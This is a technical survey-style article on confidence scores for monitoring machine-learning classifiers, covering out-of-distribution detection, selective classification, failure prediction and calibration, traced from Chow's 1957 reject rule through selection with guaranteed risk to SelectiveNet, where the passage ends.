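# Confidence scores for monitoring models: out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and failure prediction

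## Three decisions made with one confidence score

A confidence score is a number that indicates how far a user can trust a machine-learning model's output. Most research on these scores concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a species or a scan to a diagnosis. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when the right one is not on its list. The score gives the operator some grounds for treating some answers differently from others.

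Engineers use a model's confidence score to flag inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection), withhold doubtful answers (selective classification), and predict which answers are wrong (failure prediction). One score often does all three tolerably well, but a score that is better for one use can be worse for another, as an example with only ten inputs can show.

### From an input to a score

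A neural network classifier works in stages. Its hidden layers turn the input, say the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers known as features. The last layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds a constant for each class, which yields one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits v₁, …, v_K of the K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

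p_k = exp(v_k) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_K))

Suppose a pet classifier produces logits of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and −5 for rabbit. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and nearly 0. The predicted class is cat, and 0.73 is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed MSP as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs, and it is still the standard comparison.

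Other scores are computed from the logits or the features, or come from a separate model, and they need not be probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask only that the score be higher for inputs the classifier is more likely to get right. Different formulas can therefore serve as the same score if they rank inputs in the same order. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options its caller describes in text, reports (kp − 1)/(k − 1) as its confidence, where k is the number of options and p the highest probability. With three options, a p of 0.73 becomes 0.60. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, prove that for a fixed k this formula ranks inputs in the same order as p, so any cut-off on one has an equivalent on the other.

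The system accepts the classifier's answer when the confidence score reaches a threshold t and rejects it otherwise. What happens after a rejection depends on the application. For example, a doctor might read the scan, or a car might rely on its other sensors.

### Monitoring without the true labels

Once a model is in use, nobody has the true labels of new inputs. Runtime monitoring checks the model's inputs, internal states and outputs without these labels, so that a bad prediction can trigger a safeguard before it does harm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a runtime monitor as a component that identifies and rejects unsafe data while the model is running. A monitor's designers usually have no examples of unsafe inputs, so they fit it to the classifier's training data and look for inputs that differ from that data.

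A monitor of this kind does not need a confidence score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A monitor could compare the aircraft's position or the weather with operating limits the engineers specified in advance. This would catch use outside the specification, but it would miss an image that meets every limit yet looks unlike the training images, and an ordinary-looking image on which the network fails. Confidence scores are meant to catch these last two cases, and success has to be defined differently for each.

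### Correct, misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from some other distribution, and in most benchmarks they belong to none of the classifier's classes. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) gives the example of a car shown to a pet classifier. The classifier has no right answer for the car, so only ID inputs can be split into correctly classified and misclassified. This gives three groups of inputs (correct ID, misclassified ID and OOD), and each detection task separates them differently.

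OOD detection separates OOD inputs from all ID inputs, including those the model misclassifies. The detector should keep an ID photograph of a cat whether or not the model classifies it correctly.

Failure prediction, also known as misclassification detection, leaves the OOD inputs out and separates correct ID from misclassified ID.

Joint rejection separates correctly classified ID inputs from everything else, and is usually called selective classification with out-of-distribution data (SCOD). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, point out that misclassified and OOD inputs both cause failures in deployed systems, and that a good score should help to reject both. Someone who only wants to avoid acting on a wrong answer has no reason to distinguish between the two.

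Selective classification means answering some inputs and abstaining on the rest. A system can do this with any confidence score, whatever task the score was designed for. Usage varies, and Zhu and colleagues treat the term as a synonym for failure prediction. Keeping the two separate lets us ask what happens when a system abstains using a score built for OOD detection.

The tasks also differ in whether their labels depend on the network. Replacing a network with another trained on the same data can change which inputs are misclassified but not which are OOD, because being OOD depends only on the training distribution. Guérin and colleagues stress this difference and point out a related complication for the three-group picture. Inputs can also depart from the training data through covariate shift, a change such as blur or a new camera that leaves the right answer within the known classes,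 and the classifier may still classify them correctly. When they brightened images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. A monitor that rejected every image at factor 2 would reject about four correct predictions for each wrong one. It is also hard to say at which factor the images stop being in-distribution.

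One way around the difficulty is to base the goal on errors alone. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs came from. If the OOD inputs all belong to new classes, every prediction on them is wrong, so this goal is the same as joint rejection.

### Ten inputs and two scores

Take a classifier that receives ten inputs. It gets five of them right and two wrong, and the other three are OOD. Two invented scores, A and B, rate the same ten answers:

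| Inputs | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ID | .99 .97 .95 .90 .70 | .99 .97 .95 .90 .80 |
| Misclassified ID | .60 .55 | .93 .85 |
| OOD | .92 .65 .50 | .60 .55 .50 |

The usual measure for comparing confidence scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of the group to be accepted that passes against the share of the group to be rejected that passes. The area under it is the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, with ties counting as half. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and one that separates the groups perfectly has 100%.

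With ten inputs one can count the pairs by hand. For OOD detection there are seven ID inputs and three OOD inputs, hence 21 pairs. Under A, the OOD input at .92 scores below only three ID inputs. The one at .65 scores below five, and the one at .50 below all seven. That makes 15 pairs in the right order out of 21, or 71%. Under B every ID input beats every OOD input. The same counting for the other tasks gives the rest of the table:

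| Task | Accept | Reject | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | all ID | OOD | 71% | 100% |
| Failure prediction | correct ID | misclassified ID | 100% | 70% |
| Joint rejection | correct ID | misclassified ID and OOD | 92% | 88% |

B is clearly the best score for OOD detection but comes second on joint rejection. It separates the OOD inputs cleanly by placing the two misclassified inputs, at .93 and .85, among the correct ones, which OOD detection does not penalize. Xia and Bouganis explain that a score can improve at OOD detection by moving OOD inputs further from the correct ones, which also helps joint rejection, or by moving misclassified inputs closer to the correct ones, which hurts joint rejection. This conflict occurs in trained networks as well as in this invented example.

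### Accepting some answers and abstaining on the rest

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers at its threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, a system that accepts the six highest-scoring inputs has a coverage of 60%. Under A, these are the five correct inputs and the OOD input at .92, so one accepted answer in six is a failure. Under B, they are four correct inputs and both misclassified ones, so the selective risk is two in six. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls failures like these, which pass the threshold undetected, "silent".

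If the score is useful, lowering coverage should lower the risk. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted risk against coverage for a network on CIFAR-100, a harder counterpart to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of the test images when it answered all of them, and on about 6% when it answered only the half with the highest MSP. A perfect ranking would have placed every error below every correct answer, making the risk zero at any coverage up to about 71%.

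The area under this risk-coverage curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. On a finite test set, it is the average of the selective risks at all the thresholds. For the ten inputs, one accepts the top input, then the top two, and so on until all ten are accepted, and averages the ten error rates. A has an AURC of 0.222 and B has 0.239. A perfect ranking would have 0.177, not zero, because the five failures are eventually accepted too. The gap between A and B is small because their error rates differ only at the sixth step. AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, and researchers dispute the weight it gives to failures with high scores.

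A's advantage also depends on how harmful each kind of failure is. Counting failures treats an OOD input and a misclassified ID input as equally harmful, but Xia and Bouganis let the harm differ, with a penalty of β for accepting a misclassified input and 1 − β for accepting an OOD one. At six accepted inputs, A's one OOD input gives a total penalty of 1 − β, and B's two misclassified inputs give 2β. B is therefore the better choice at that coverage if accepting an OOD input is more than twice as harmful as accepting a misclassified one.

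The other is the mixture of inputs. Joint-rejection AUROC is an average of two comparisons, correct against misclassified and correct against OOD, weighted by the numbers of misclassified and OOD inputs. If each of the three OOD inputs arrives twice, with the same scores as before, A's joint AUROC falls from 92% to 90% and B's rises from 88% to 92.5%, even though neither the scores nor the classifier has changed. An operator can choose β by thinking about consequences, but can't control the proportion of OOD inputs in live use and usually doesn't know it.

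### Calibration is a different property from ranking

Every measure so far depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table, or dividing it by ten, leaves all the AUROCs, error rates and areas unchanged, provided the threshold is changed in the same way. It does affect whether a score can be read as the probability that the prediction is correct.

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 are expected to be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and average confidence across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. The paper also compares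 a small 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Calibration describes groups of predictions. As Brom and Weigang note, it does not tell a user anything about a single answer or guarantee that right answers score above wrong ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary models that forecast share prices. One is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on every forecast. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC for failure prediction is 50% because every forecast has the same score. The other is right only 40% of the time, but it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.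 It has a large calibration error of 0.4, but its AUROC is 100%, and an investor who ignored every forecast marked 0.4 would never lose money on a wrong one. Real classifiers can partly resemble the second model. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the MSP on wrongly classified CIFAR-10 images averaged 80%, far too high to be read as the chance of being right, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%.

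Repairing calibration may therefore do nothing for a monitor. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change which inputs are accepted at each coverage, so the selective risk stays the same. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant T before the softmax. This never changes the order of the classes for a given input, but it can change the order of the inputs. The pet classifier's logits of 5, 4 and −5 gave an MSP of 0.73, while another image with logits of 2, 0 and 0 gets 0.79 and ranks above it. With T = 2, the MSPs become 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses the ranking. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Galil and colleagues found consistent gains in AUROC from temperature scaling across a large collection of image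 classifiers, while Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed selective performance.

A calibrated probability is still useful when someone must weigh it against the consequences of a decision, or when the system cannot abstain. But the usual definition of calibration covers only ID data and fits OOD inputs badly. A pet classifier has no chance of naming a car correctly, yet the largest of K softmax values is always at least 1/K, so with three classes the MSP for the car cannot fall below 33%.

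## Rejecting doubtful and unfamiliar inputs, 1957 to 2016

Some of the earliest research on withholding doubtful answers concerned machines that read printed characters. A machine reading the numerals on a bank check can pass an unclear digit to a clerk, which usually costs less than entering a wrong amount. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, worked out when a machine should withhold its answer.

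Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, considered a machine that passes a character printed in magnetic ink under a read head and samples the electrical signal at several points. Worn print and noise in the device distort the signal, so two different characters can produce the same samples v. Chow assumed that the designer knows how often each character i occurs, p_i, and the probability density of v when the character is i, F(v | i). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each of the c characters once the machine has seen v:

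P(i | v) = p_i F(v | i) / (p₁ F(v | 1) + … + p_c F(v | c))

### Chow's rule for doubtful answers

Let a correct reading cost W_c, a rejection W_r and a misreading W_m, with W_c the smallest and W_m the largest. If the machine answers, it should name the most probable character, since any other choice is more likely to be wrong. Write P for that character's probability. Answering has an expected cost of P·W_c + (1 − P)·W_m, while rejecting costs W_r whatever the character is. Answering is the cheaper option when

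P ≥ (W_m − W_r) / (W_m − W_c)

The right-hand side depends only on the losses, so this rule, known as Chow's rule, uses the same constant for every input. If correct readings incur no loss, the constant is 1 − W_r/W_m.

Suppose a misread digit costs the bank $20 and having a clerk read it costs $1. The threshold is then 0.95. If the machine gives a digit a 97% chance of being a 4, answering costs 60 cents on average, which is less than the clerk costs, so the machine should answer. At 90%, answering costs $2 on average, so the digit should go to the clerk. The most probable of ten digits always has a probability of at least 10%, so rejecting never saves money if it costs more than 90% as much as an error.

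The single constant works only if all misreadings are equally harmful. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. When the harms differ, the machine has to compute the expected loss from each possible answer, compare these with the loss from rejecting, and choose the option with the smallest loss.

An engineer may not know the costs but may know how many rejected characters the clerks can handle. Chow proved that the same rule, a threshold on P, gives the lowest error rate of all rules with a given rejection rate. The engineer sets the threshold to produce the desired rejection rate.

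Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) added that the error rate follows directly from the rejection rates. An answer with probability P has a 1 − P chance of being wrong, so the values of P are enough to calculate how many inputs each threshold rejects and how many errors should remain, without knowing the true digits. If 800 of 1,000 digits have a P of 0.99, 150 have 0.90 and 50 have 0.60, answering all of them should produce 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 errors. A threshold of 0.95 sends 200 digits to the clerk and leaves about 8 errors among the other 800.

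### When the probabilities are only estimates

All of this requires correct class probabilities, and Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are hard to obtain. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell examined the consequences in a 1972 paper. They proposed using Chow's relation to check a model. If the share of unlabeled inputs that the system rejects differs from the share the model predicts, the model is wrong. They also showed that if the model is right, averaging 1 − P over unlabeled inputs gives a less variable estimate of the error rate than counting mistakes on the same number of labeled ones. But when they estimated the model's parameters from a limited sample, this estimate was too low. The method's performance depended on the ratio of training examples to measurements per input.

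*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, so that a class whose probabilities are too high can have a stricter threshold than the others. This helped in classifying remote-sensing images.

Character recognition researchers nevertheless continued to rank answers by confidence and reject the lowest. For a conference on reading handwritten census forms, more than 25 organizations submitted confidence data along with their classifications of a set of digits. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) fits curves of error rate against rejection rate to these data.

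### Inputs far from all the training data

Chow's rule also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes and follows the distributions in the model. Bayes' rule divides by a sum over the known characters, so their probabilities add up to one even when the input is a stain rather than a character.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a classifier uses a single measurement x to distinguish two equally common classes. In each class, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in the first class and 4 in the second. The table gives the results of Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.9 for three values of x. It also gives the mixture density, the denominator in Bayes' rule, which measures how common values near x are across both classes.

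| x | Highest class probability | Mixture density | Chow's rule (at least 0.9) | Density rule (at least 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.054 | reject | accept |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | accept | accept |
| 12 | 1.0000 | 0.000000000000003 | accept | reject |

The measurement x = 12 is eight standard deviations from the center of the nearer class, and neither class would realistically produce it. But the first class is even less likely to produce it than the second, so the second gets a probability of almost exactly one. Chow's rule accepts this input more readily than a perfectly typical member of the second class. (Theorists in 2023 and 2024 derived a joint rule for both kinds of rejection, of which Chow's rule is the special case without OOD inputs.)

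The density rule in the last column rejects x = 12 but accepts x = 2, where the two classes are equally probable. *A Family of Measures for Best Top-n Class-Selective Decision Rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) credits Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson with first proposing a threshold on the mixture density, in 1993. They called this distance rejection and distinguished it from Chow's ambiguity rejection. Ambiguity rejection removes a region between the classes in a plot of the measurements, and distance rejection removes the region outside all of them.

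Ambiguity and novelty have different causes. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace ambiguity to classes that overlap in the available measurements, or to a model too simple to draw the right boundary. More training data may not fix either problem. An input may be novel because the training set did not cover its situation, a sensor has broken, conditions have drifted, or someone has constructed the input to deceive the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues also note that a novelty detector can run as a separate filter in front of any classifier, because it only compares inputs with the training data, while ambiguity rejection needs information from the classifier.

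Neural networks made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Chow's machine modeled the density of each character's signals, so its rejection test already computed the mixture density, which measures how common an input is. A network trained to output class probabilities learns only the relative probabilities of the classes, so users who want the density have to estimate it separately.

Bishop (1994) took this approach in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, with a network that monitored oil flow through pipelines. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, measured novelty using the density of the training inputs, and studied how it related to the reliability of the network's outputs. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modeled normal medical signals as a mixture of Gaussians and flagged epileptic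 seizures as departures from that model. Low density was still the standard criterion for novelty when Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) wrote *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*.

Chow's threshold follows from costs, but it is less clear how to choose a density threshold. Roberts and Tarassenko reused the threshold that had controlled their model's growth during training. *On-Board Diagnosis of Car Catalytic Converters Using Statistical Pattern Recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) treats unknown inputs as one more class, spread evenly over a region of volume V, and applies Bayes' rule. Setting a density threshold of C is then equivalent to assuming that a share C / (1/V + C) of all inputs belongs to the unknown class.

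In the example above, if the unknown class is spread evenly over the 20 units from −8 to 12, its density is 0.05. The threshold of 0.01 then corresponds to an unknown share of 0.01 / (0.05 + 0.01), or one input in six. An engineer who expects far fewer unknown inputs should set a lower threshold, and one who expects them to cluster near the known classes should not assume an even spread. Anyone who uses the density rule is therefore making an assumption about unseen inputs, even if they never state it.

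Boatas and colleagues used both ambiguity and distance rejection to tell whether a car's catalytic converter had worn out. They had data from only two converters, a fresh one and one aged to the legal emission limit, because aging more on a test bench was expensive. They counted an ambiguity rejection as 0.3 of an error, so a diagnosis needed a probability of at least 0.7, and they rejected inputs with a density below 0.02. Distance rejection alone could not distinguish a converter partway through its life, which is still good, from one worn far beyond the limit. The engineers therefore labeled one region of unfamiliar measurements as probably good and another as probably worse than the limit. They had not yet measured the false-alarm rate, so the paper does not establish how well the rules work on the road.

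### Risk and coverage without known probabilities

Chow's derivation starts from known probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can guarantee when all it has is a set of labeled examples. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, f and g. The first is an ordinary classifier, and g(x) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the system answers on input x. For inputs X with true labels Y, they define

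coverage: Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

Here E is the average over the input distribution, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a system answers 80% of its inputs and gives wrong answers on 4% of all inputs, its selective risk is 5%.

These definitions let an engineer seek the highest coverage that keeps risk at or below, say, 2%, without assigning a penalty to rejection. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based one. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage any learning method could achieve. The curve runs from ordinary classification, with full coverage, to what they call perfect learning, where the system answers only when it is certain to be right.

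The analysis of perfect learning assumes a noise-free problem, in which every input has one correct label and the set of classifiers under consideration includes one that is always right. The strategy keeps every classifier that fits all the training examples and answers only where these classifiers all agree. The perfect classifier fits every training example, so it is always kept, and a unanimous answer cannot be wrong.

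For example, suppose a component fails above some unknown temperature, and tests show that it survives 30 degrees and fails at 50. Any cut-off from 30 up to 50 fits both results. The strategy predicts survival at 20 degrees and failure at 70, and abstains at 40. It abstains because it has seen too few examples, not because the classes overlap, which they cannot do in a noise-free problem. A test at 40 degrees would narrow the range of possible cut-offs.

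If the set contains a finite number |F| of classifiers and the system has m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (1/m) · O(|F| + ln(1/δ))

The O stands for a quantity that grows no faster than the expression in brackets. For a fixed set of classifiers, the share of rejected inputs therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage.

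The guarantee can fail when the set is infinite. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line or plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any error-free system has to reject every input. On some other distributions, such as finite mixtures of Gaussians, the same strategy still has guaranteed coverage. It is also practical for these linear classifiers. The system adds the new input to the training set, once with each label, and checks whether a line or plane can still separate the classes. If it can in both cases, classifiers that fit the training data disagree about the input, and the system abstains.

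This optimal strategy depends on disagreement among many classifiers, which a single classifier's class probabilities may not reflect. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that the strategy does not threshold a confidence score. The strategy relies on a strong assumption. In the example, the system would predict failure at 1,000 degrees with complete certainty, and it would be right only because a single cut-off applies at every temperature. The coverage guarantee also holds only for new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. Their follow-up, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the noise-free assumption and showed that an abstaining system can match the best classifier in the set on the inputs it answers. Carrying out that strategy exactly requires finding the classifier with the fewest training errors, which can require an impractical amount of computation.

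### One baseline for errors and unfamiliar inputs

By 2016 deep networks were far more accurate than the classifiers in this earlier work, and their softmax outputs looked like the class probabilities that Chow's rule needs. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the largest of those outputs, the MSP, could detect both misclassified and OOD inputs. In effect they applied Chow's threshold to estimated probabilities and used the same score to detect novel inputs, although their paper does not cite Chow, Bishop, or El-Yaniv and Wiener.

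The method needed no extra training. They took an ordinary classifier, recorded the MSP on each test input, and measured how well it separated one group of inputs from another. For error detection, the groups were the correctly and incorrectly classified images from the classifier's own test set. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, along with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Test set | Classifier's error rate | AUROC for errors | Mean MSP on errors | Precision-recall area for errors | Same area for random flags |
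|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 86% | 48% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% | 43% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% | 62% | 21% |

The AUROC falls as the task gets harder, but the area under the precision-recall curve is highest on CIFAR-100, partly because errors are so common there. This area summarizes precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, as the threshold loosens to catch more of the errors. On MNIST, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by almost sixty to one, so even a very good ranking produces many false alarms.

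To test OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the classifiers images from other datasets. The MSP separated CIFAR-10 images from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, with an AUROC of 95%, and CIFAR-100 images from SUN with an AUROC of 91%. For the MNIST classifier, the AUROC was 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 85% against notMNIST, which consists of letters in various typefaces.

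Results on text varied more. A classifier of film reviews had an AUROC of 82% for detecting its own errors and 95% for detecting reviews of other products. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics detected text from five other topics with an AUROC of 75%. The weakest result came from a network trained on *Wall Street Journal* newswire to label each word with its part of speech. Its AUROC was 96% for its own errors but only 61% for words from weblogs, not far above chance. Its average MSP on the weblog words was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the low figure to the similarity in style between weblogs and newswire. Tweets differ more from newswire, and the AUROC for them was 80%.

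### High confidence on noise

The MNIST classifier also assigned images of random Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%. This seems to contradict the AUROC of 90% for separating noise from digits.

The high confidence comes from the exponential in the softmax. With ten classes and ten equal logits, the MSP is 10%. If one logit is 4.5 higher than nine equal ones, the MSP is 91%, and with a lead of 7 it is 99%. Noise rarely produces ten equal logits, and a moderate accidental lead is enough for a high MSP. Ordinary training does not make the network produce nearly equal logits on inputs that are not digits.

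AUROC, however, depends only on the order of the scores. Most digits scored even higher than the noise, so a threshold close to 1 could remove much of the noise and keep most of the digits. But an operator who treated the MSP as a true probability and used Chow's formula might set the threshold at 0.9, and a typical noise image would pass it. An MSP threshold therefore has to be based on scores observed on real data rather than on Chow's formula alone.

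### Detecting a change that causes few errors

Two speech experiments in the same paper suggest what the MSP responds to. In the first, Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains to the recordings. The noise more than doubled the number of errors in the network's phonetic transcriptions, and the MSP separated noisy from clean recordings with an AUROC of 98% to 100%.

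The second experiment used a different network that was much more robust to noise, with an error rate of 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. The MSP was far worse at detecting the distortion, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant noise and an average of 80% over all the conditions, which included Chinese speech. The researchers attributed this to the small change in accuracy. The two systems also differed in architecture and in what they predicted, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but the explanation is plausible because the MSP depends only on the classifier's output.

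For this second network, Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector they called an abnormality module. They added a decoder that tries to reconstruct the input from the network's internal features, then trained a small scorer to tell clean training examples from artificially noised ones. The module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% on noises that were not used in its training. They argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs may matter even when the network handles them well, which is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know that a microphone has moved to a noisier room. But a system that used the module to withhold answers would discard many predictions as reliable as those on clean speech.

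### Two different tests of the same score

The 2016 paper tests failure prediction and OOD detection separately, and neither set of tests measures joint rejection. Its 93% for errors on CIFAR-10 and 95% for SUN scenes therefore cannot be combined into a figure for how well the MSP would reject everything the classifier gets wrong.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the OOD tests include all the ID test images or only the correctly classified ones. The reported proportions suggest only the correctly classified ones, because the ID share of the test against Gaussian noise falls as the classifiers make more errors, from 50% for MNIST to 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. The choice matters most for CIFAR-100, where about a fifth of the images are misclassified. Including those images among the inputs to accept would penalize the MSP for giving low scores to wrong answers, which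 the error test rewards.

Some of the OOD datasets contain inputs that belong to none of the classes the network knows, such as newsgroup posts on topics left out of training. Others are cases of covariate shift, where the known classes still apply. Product reviews can still be positive or negative, and words in weblogs can still be labeled by part of speech, so the network may well be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not report how often the newswire network mislabeled the weblog words, so the AUROC of 61% could mean that the MSP failed to flag many errors or that the network made few.

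## Selective classification and failure prediction in deep networks, 2017 to 2022

Hendrycks and Gimpel had shown that MSP ranks right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but an operator still has to choose a threshold. Chow's formula gives the right threshold only if the class probabilities are correct, and a deep network's softmax outputs are often not correct probabilities. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv instead used labeled examples to choose the threshold and provided a guarantee on the resulting error rate. Over the next few years, other researchers tried to improve the score itself, mostly using small image datasets and networks that are now dated.

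### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), starts from a trained classifier and any confidence score. The user supplies m labeled examples held out from training, a target error rate, and a small allowed probability δ that the guarantee fails.

SGR sorts the held-out examples by confidence and tries the score of the middle one as a threshold. Suppose n examples pass and the classifier gets e of them wrong. The observed error rate e/n could be low by luck, so SGR computes an upper bound b on the true selective risk by solving

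Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ/k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors among n answers if the true error rate were b. If b is below the target, the system can answer more inputs, so SGR tries a lower threshold. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes k = log₂ m steps, rounded up. SGR divides δ by k so that the chance of any of the k bounds failing stays below δ.

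For example, with 5,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.001, k is 13. If a threshold accepts 1,000 examples and the classifier labels them all correctly, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^1000 = 0.001/13, which gives b = 0.94%. So even with no errors, 1,000 accepted examples are too few to guarantee an error rate of 0.5%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores. One was MSP. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with some units randomly switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two were almost equally good on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, MSP was much better: at 60% coverage its error rate was about 10%, against more than 20% for dropout. They therefore used MSP for the guarantees, choosing the threshold on one half of each dataset's validation images and testing it on the other half. These are their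 results for a target of 2% and δ = 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence:

| Task | Network | Coverage on test half | Error rate on test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 1.9% |

In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's five most probable classes. The last row is the paper's best-known result. The network answered almost 60% of ImageNet images, with a top-5 error of at most 2%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability. An older network, VGG-16, answered 54% under the same guarantee.

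The published bound looks slightly too low for the stated confidence. The threshold accepted 59.4% of roughly 25,000 held-out images with an error rate of 1.81%, or about 269 errors among 14,800 accepted images. With these numbers, δ = 0.001 and k = 15, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%. This does not affect the method, and the error rate on the test half stayed below 2%.

SGR is also not guaranteed to reach the target error rate. If the score ranks errors badly, the bound SGR returns may be far above the target, so the user has to check it.

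The guarantee depends on live inputs coming from the same distribution as the held-out examples, because the equation treats the accepted held-out examples as random draws from the inputs the system will accept in use. Suppose one live input in ten shows something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 30% of these pass the threshold. Out of 1,000 inputs, the ResNet-50 system would accept about 534 ordinary images with 10 errors, plus 30 unfamiliar images, all misclassified, giving a selective risk of about 7%. Adding held-out images from the original distribution would tighten the bound but would not make it apply to the new inputs.

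### Networks that learn to abstain

SGR uses a classifier that is already trained, but a network that will classify only some inputs might do better if it were trained for that purpose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) compare this in *SelectiveNet* to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should get a better grade than one who spreads the same effort over all ten.

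Their network, also named SelectiveNet, has a shared body with three outputs. The prediction head names the class, and the selection head produces a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the confidence score. The third, auxiliary head also names the class, but only during training. The network minimizes

L = α · [r + λ · max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α) · L_h

Here r is the selective risk on the training examples, weighted by the selection head's outputs, and φ is the average of those outputs, which serves as the coverage. The user sets the target coverage c. Without the squared penalty, the network could lower its risk by rejecting nearly every example. The experiments use λ = 32, so a network that covers 70% of the examples when the target is 80% has a penalty of 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. The penalty is zero once coverage reaches the target.

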